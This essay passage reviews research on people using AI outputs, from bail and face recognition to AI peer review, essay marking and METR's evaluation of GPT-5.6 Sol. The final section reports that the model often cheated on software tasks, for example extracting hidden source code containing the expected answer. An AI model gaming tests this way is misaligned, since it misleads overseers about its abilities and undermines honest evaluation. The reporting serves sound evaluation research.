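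Access to the tool reduced a combined index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068). The researchers specified the separate hospital measures before the trial but not the method of combining them, which is a reason for some caution about the index.

The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, but they chose different families when they had it. Their choices improved, though not because they followed the score, since they investigated high-scoring families no more often than before. Children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate later had far more signs of harm than average if the team lacked the tool, but only slightly more if the team had it (p = 0.070 for the improvement). According to the discussion notes, teams with the tool talked more about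 who cared for the child and how the family's situation had changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added to it.

The benefit came mainly in uncertain cases. For about half of the children, the discussion notes contained a question mark or words such as "unclear", and in this group access to the tool reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations. In the other half it made no difference. The uncertainty in the notes was about the family rather than the score, but this is some of the best field evidence that experts can use an AI output well when a case is unclear.

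The evidence that the workers improved on the tool is weaker. State law requires some investigations whatever the score, so the trial could not include a group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, under assumptions that favoured the tool. The teams with the tool did slightly better than this rule, but the difference in harm was not statistically significant. The simulated rule also could not use the new allegation, and a model that could use the hotline worker's notes might do much better.

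### What advisers knew about their students

Advisers at Georgia State University had even more private information, because they talked to the students. In a trial that began in 2016, 520 new students received intensive advice from a small group of specially trained advisers, who could also see software predictions of which students were at risk. Another 517 had ordinary advisers. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the intensive group. Of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State found significant benefits.

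That result does not isolate the effect of the advisers' judgement, since the programme combined software, training and more attention. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for evidence of that judgement in the records of 5,269 meetings. They used the method that Alur and colleagues had used with doctors to test whether an adviser's action still predicted a student's later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Five kinds of action did, and they made up about two-thirds of all the actions advisers took.

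Unlike the doctors' predictions, though, advice is meant to change the outcome. Suppose that advisers sent randomly chosen students to a tutor, and tutoring helped everyone. The action would predict better grades even though the advisers had used no judgement at all. Schechtman and colleagues therefore require three things before they call an action expert:

- It improves the student's result.
- The adviser chose it because of something outside the algorithm's data.
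- It helps more because of that particular fact.

In one case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser chose a timetable with classrooms close together. The student went on to get good grades. This seems to meet all three conditions, but the researchers prove that numerical records of this kind can never establish them. Under a standard assumption, passing the test is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Two-thirds of the actions might therefore have been expert, but the true share could be lower.

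The generous reading is more plausible because the advisers' written comments often mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. But the researchers did not have the risk predictions that the advisers saw at the time, so the study cannot show how the advisers dealt with an unclear prediction.

### The outcome that nobody sees

In the United States, a judge often decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. If the judge releases the defendant, records show whether that person misses a court date or is arrested again. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The records therefore show what happens after a judge overrides a recommendation to detain, but not what would have happened if a judge had followed a recommendation to release instead of overriding it.

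One way around this is to compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases by chance. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Released defendants who then broke the rules | 9 | 16 | 7 |

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 20 more, then about 7 of those 20, or 35%, break the rules. Researchers can use that rate to estimate how often some of the defendants the strict judge detained would have broken the rules if released. Neither judge released the riskiest 20, so researchers have to estimate their behaviour from the trend.

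Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed quasi-experimental tools for this problem, which rely on variation in the real system instead of an experiment. They applied the tools to bail decisions in a US city. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

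Most judges seem to find too many exceptions, as in Meehl's broken-leg argument. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues have suggestive evidence that these judges relied more on relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

A court might therefore want to give its best judges more freedom to override. It would need to identify them from one set of cases and check their performance on another, since a few judges in any large group will look good by luck. The figures cover overrides of every kind, so they do not show whether judges do better when the algorithm only slightly favours one decision.

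Other researchers avoid the problem of missing outcomes by studying only what judges decide. Bail judges in Kentucky already saw a risk score, and in June 2011 they began to receive recommendations too. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), a summary of the research, explains that the recommendations appeared only for scores below a cut-off. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off had almost the same risk, so a sudden difference in their treatment must come from the recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

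The recommendation should have added little to what the judges could learn about a defendant from the score. Albright thinks it worked by reducing the judges' liability for mistakes, much as doctors' decisions looked more reasonable to the public when they agreed with standard AI advice. A recommendation can turn an ambiguous score into a definite instruction without adding any evidence. The admissions officers received scores without recommendations and showed no clear response to higher scores, although the two settings differ in many other ways. Albright measured decisions but not their results, so her finding does not show whether the extra leniency was wise.

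Public pressure can also change how closely judges follow an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more closely did not make it noticeably more useful.

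Researchers can also ask whether introducing a tool improved results overall, without settling who was right about each defendant. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia, which Lee and colleagues summarise, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Judges used the scores less over time, and the tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected. This comparison needs only observed outcomes, but it measures the tool and the judges together, so it cannot show whether the judges misused good advice or rightly ignored bad advice.

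In a randomised trial, the cleanest version of this approach, Imai and colleagues varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment and found little effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour. However, Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge, who might have belonged to the 90% or the 10%.

### When a list of look-alikes becomes a suspect

Police face recognition produces an openly ambiguous output. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a poor frame from a security camera, with a database of known faces and ranks the most similar ones. If the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate may be the innocent person who looks most like the picture, so an officer has to decide whether the list contains the right person.

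In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. A search of the state's driving-licence photographs had produced an old picture of him. The report on this result warned that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification. Detectives then showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had watched video of the theft but had not witnessed it in person, and she picked him out. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

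Three years later, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and another photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit, nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. Her visible pregnancy was a broken-leg fact that the software could not take into account, but it did not prevent the arrest.

In both cases, a line-up seemed to confirm the software's suggestion, but it was not independent evidence. The software had chosen these people because they looked like the person in the picture, and that resemblance also makes a witness more likely to choose them by mistake.

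Suppose, with invented numbers, that police think there is a 20% chance that their suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect half the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 5% of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt from 20% to 71%. But if a face search has found an innocent look-alike whom the witness would pick 30% of the time, being picked raises it only to 29%. The June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit addresses this problem by barring Detroit police from arresting someone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

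People also find such lists difficult outside criminal investigations. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

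The software has improved a great deal since then, but reading its output is still difficult. A better system finds closer look-alikes, which are harder to reject when the culprit is missing from the database. The passport officers' results also fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because an officer who wrongly approves an application may never find out.

### How experts present an uncertain forecast

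Williams's case also shows how a result can seem more certain as it passes from one person to the next. The software produced a list, the list became a lead in a report, and the detectives treated the lead as a suspect. Many public officials likewise receive an AI result only after an expert has interpreted it, so the expert's presentation affects how ambiguous the result looks.

Virginia Leavell, Paul Leonardi and their co-authors studied two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes the research, which draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both organisations used UrbanSim, a simulation that applies machine learning to predict how a policy will affect housing, land prices and traffic 20 years ahead.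 The software gave speculative scenarios the same polish and apparent precision as more reliable ones.

The planners at Ocean emphasised the simulation's detail. They showed the public three-dimensional graphics and spoke of what "will happen". People there came to treat the simulation as the future itself and saw little need for the planners. The planners at Mountain used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and presented the model as one aid among several. People there kept the model separate from reality and continued to rely on the planners to interpret it.

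The researchers conclude that experts keep their authority when they preserve an appropriate amount of uncertainty. The finding is about authority, not accuracy. Because the researchers studied only two organisations, other differences between the regions might also explain the result.

Mountain's approach also has a drawback, because its planners limited the public's part in the modelling and so made it harder for outsiders to challenge the planners' own mistakes. The Greek teachers who gave too much weight to a harsh mark did so even when they thought a colleague had suggested it, so people can defer too much to a human interpreter as well as to a machine. A planner could instead show the range of plausible forecasts and explain what would change them, so that the audience could see the uncertainty without having to take the planner's word for it. UrbanSim's forecasts extend 20 years ahead,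 so people in both regions will have to wait a long time to find out whose plans were better.

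## Comparisons of people and AI as judges of open-ended work

An essay, a research paper or a piece of medical advice may never have a single right assessment, so researchers often check an AI's judgement against a person's. This works only as far as competent people agree with each other. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI that accepted only half of the papers one committee accepted would therefore have matched that committee's acceptances about as well as the other committee did.

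### When more than one rating is correct

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how to validate AI judges, which are language models that rate other AI systems' output for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. Developers usually ask several people to rate the same items, reduce their ratings to one label per item, and count how often the AI judge gives the same label. But some items have more than one correct rating, known as *rating indeterminacy*, because the instructions are ambiguous or people disagree on principle. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone reads it.

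In an invented example, people and two AI judges rate 100 chatbot replies as helpful or unhelpful. For 60 replies, only one rating is defensible. For the other 40, either rating is defensible, but the people have to choose one and choose "helpful".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible ratings on the 60 clear replies | 50 | 60 |
| Ratings that match the human label on the other 40 | 40 | 10 |
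| Agreement with the human labels | 90% | 70% |
| Defensible ratings overall | 90% | 100% |

Judge A scores higher on agreement, although it made ten indefensible ratings and Judge B made none. The same thing can happen when one of the judges is a person. If the labels come from the same people the AI is being compared with, their ratings are correct by definition, and the AI can at best match them.

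Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, instead of only one. When raters must choose one answer and split evenly between "helpful" and "unhelpful", they may hold opposite views, or they may all find both answers acceptable and have picked one arbitrarily. Letting them select both shows which is the case. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models, AI judges selected using the usual single-answer ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the multiple-answer ratings.

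With the fuller ratings, the standard still depends on human judgement, because raters decide which answers are reasonable and can overlook one. The ratings also can't show which of two reasonable answers is better. People often have to make that choice, as when a doctor chooses between several acceptable ways to manage a patient.

### Scientists as judges of peer review

Kim and colleagues avoided the single human label in a different way, by having scientists rate individual criticisms rather than checking whether an AI reviewer reached the same verdict on a paper as the human reviewers. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist worked on papers in their own subfield and judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

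The human reviews were the official ones the journals had published. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the papers' data and code and search the web. They stated their criticisms as definite claims.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
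| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the AI systems, but many of their correct points were minor. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human on each paper, while the other two systems did not differ significantly from that person. Part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from a rule that limited the AI reviewers to five points per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, which raises the average importance of the remaining points, although Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a handicap for the AI.

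About a quarter of the AI's criticisms (26.0%) had no counterpart in any human review. Of these, 81.8% were correct, and 48.1% were also significant and well supported, almost exactly the rate for the best human reviewers' criticisms. Some of the real problems that the experts missed were in the computer code, which one of the scientists admitted to not checking regularly because it takes too long.

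Still, nearly one in five of the AI-only points was wrong or unclear, so someone has to check them. In one case, Claude claimed that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation to correct it. Any patient reader could have caught that error, but others are apparent only to people who know the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the scientist who rated the criticism considered it irrelevant, because physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, normally keep those details within the collaboration. In their comments, the scientists most often faulted the AIs for not knowing such norms, which human experts know but papers seldom state.

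The scientists' ratings are not a firm ground truth either. When two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Most criticisms were correct, so even two people who each approved 89% of them at random would agree about 80% of the time. The scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginal or unimportant.

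Kim and colleagues also had AI models rate the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists 87.9% of the time on correctness and 56.7% on significance, about as often as the scientists matched each other. By the usual standard, that makes it about as good a judge of criticisms as a scientist, though these percentages don't show which is right when the two disagree.

### Why three AI reviewers are worth less than three opinions

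Kim and colleagues also compared the criticisms in different reviews of the same paper. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and used a language model to decide whether both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The complaints matched in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairs from two humans.

This sixfold difference somewhat exaggerates how repetitive the AI systems are, because two short lists of major problems will overlap more than two long lists that include small ones. After a rough correction using the reviews' average lengths, an AI's criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, compared with about 0.3 between two humans' reviews, which makes the AI reviewers about three times as repetitive.

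Even so, an editor who adds a second and third AI reviewer gets less each time. One AI raised 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had made. If three AI systems had found these points independently, together they would have raised

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ ≈ 61%

They actually raised 46.3%, about what two independent reviewers would have managed. (Some human criticisms may be too specialised for any current AI to raise, which would lower the total even if the systems were independent.)

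Agreement between AI reviewers is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI's criticism has an 82% chance of being correct, and a second AI makes the same criticism. If the second AI is twice as likely to repeat a correct criticism as a wrong one, the probability rises to 90%. If it is equally likely to repeat either, because both models misread papers in the same way, the probability stays at 82%. The study did not report how often the AI reviewers shared mistakes, so three matching AI reviews could be strong confirmation or almost none.

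Criticisms from an AI and a human reviewer matched in 5.1% of pairs, only slightly more often than criticisms from two humans. Adding a first AI to a panel of human reviewers therefore brings nearly as much variety as adding another person.

### Essays and the missing second marker

University essays have no answer key like the one the Greek teachers had when they corrected planted marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, from May 2026, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The AI gave each essay a definite mark out of 100, which the researchers compared with the official mark. Expert markers had awarded the official marks, and the universities had moderated them under their normal procedures.

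British universities group marks into classes, such as a first (70 and above) or a 2:1 (60 to 69). The AI matched the official class for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers summarise this as about half, although weighting the three rates by the number of essays gives 44%. They suspect that Cambridge's figure was highest because its grades had the narrowest range. A narrow range would also raise the match rate of a marker who gave every essay the most common class without reading it.

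Whether half is a poor result depends on how often a second person would have awarded the same class, which the university's announcement does not report. That rate could be well below 100%, because each of the middle classes is only ten marks wide. If two markers always differ by five marks, and the first one's marks are spread evenly across a class, the second will award a different class half of the time. A fair comparison would have another expert mark each essay without seeing the official result, then score both that expert and the AI against the official result in the same way.

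The AI's marks also clustered in the middle. Every system gave several points less to essays that people had marked at 75, and several points more to those marked at 50. A second human marker would produce some of this pattern too. A very high mark often comes from a slightly generous marker, so the next person will tend to give the essay less. If, to use invented numbers, the average mark were 62 and 30% of the variation in marks came from the markers rather than the essays, a second person would give the essays marked at 75 about 71 on average, and those marked at 50 about 54.

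This effect can't explain all the findings. According to co-author Alexandru Marcoci, the AI gives middling marks to all submissions. A second person's marks would cover the same range as the first person's. The AI also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. These patterns are better reasons to doubt the AI's marking than the match rate is. As with the peer reviews, the models' marks were much closer to each other than to the human marks, so averaging three models' marks would correct little.

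Newer tests also suggest that AI models lag behind people in this kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Human opinion was the standard there too, but METR's staff are well placed to say whether they could use a test.

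### Whether doctors can improve an AI's answer

Researchers can ask whether a person's changes improve an AI's work, rather than compare the person's judgement with the AI's. OpenAI did this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write about 48,000 criteria for good replies. Very different replies can meet the same criteria, so this method is better suited to questions with several good answers than comparison with a single reference answer would be.

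According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who edited replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, while doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 were better than those from doctors.

The doctors may have done better than this suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that writing chat messages is not normally part of their job, and the scores cover completeness and communication as well as accuracy. GPT-4.1 did the scoring and was also one of the models compared. OpenAI found that its scores matched doctors' assessments about as often as doctors matched each other, but this again does not show who is right when the model and the doctors differ. If a doctor corrects one dangerous sentence in an otherwise good reply, the score may barely change,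 but the correction could matter a great deal to the patient.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes HealthBench Professional, a later and harder test that OpenAI released in 2026. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, compared with 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI built the test and sells the winning system. More importantly, the test did not repeat the editing experiment. The doctors wrote their own replies, so the results do not show whether they could still have improved the AI's.

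### What software reviewers say they do

Software developers face a version of this problem in code review, where a second developer usually has to approve a change before it becomes part of a program. AI systems now write many of these changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered matched questions about changes written by people and by AI. One question described an ambiguous case, in which part of a change is probably not wrong but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available.

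| What the reviewer would typically do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block it until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

This could be under-reliance, since the question describes the same degree of doubt in both cases. But the reviewers have a reason to treat the cases differently. Someone who wrote a change themselves can usually explain what it is for and why it looks odd, while someone who prompted an AI to write it may not know. Among the respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40% mentioned the AI's lack of knowledge of the project, and 30% mentioned unclear intentions or doubts that anyone understood the code. Blocking a change may be sensible when nobody can explain it.

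The survey records what reviewers say they would do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. But in one smaller study, students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, and in another, developers who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking. Neither the survey nor these studies show whether reviewers who would block AI-written changes stop more faulty changes than they delay good ones.

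### One test, three results

People sometimes cannot interpret a result clearly because they have not decided what it should measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

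| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same set of attempts can produce very different results depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (three out of seven) if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, which would put the model's time horizon above 50 hours.

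The choice between these rules depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants honest work from the model should count cheating as failure. None of the three rules directly measures what the model could do if it were unable to cheat, because a model that cheated on a task might or might not have solved it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts, which may seem neutral, left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and that is why the interval is so wide. More attempts at the same tasks would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which rule to use.

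Besides cheating, METR has to decide how to count failed human attempts, since its estimates of how long tasks take people come from successful ones. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, an independent analyst calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The estimated pace of progress hardly changes, because the adjustment affects old and new models similarly. A rule about cheating affects models less evenly, because some cheat more than others. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

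METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its experts resolved the ambiguity with information from outside the test, using the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores supplied by OpenAI. They concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks. OpenAI, which developed the model, also had to approve the publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.
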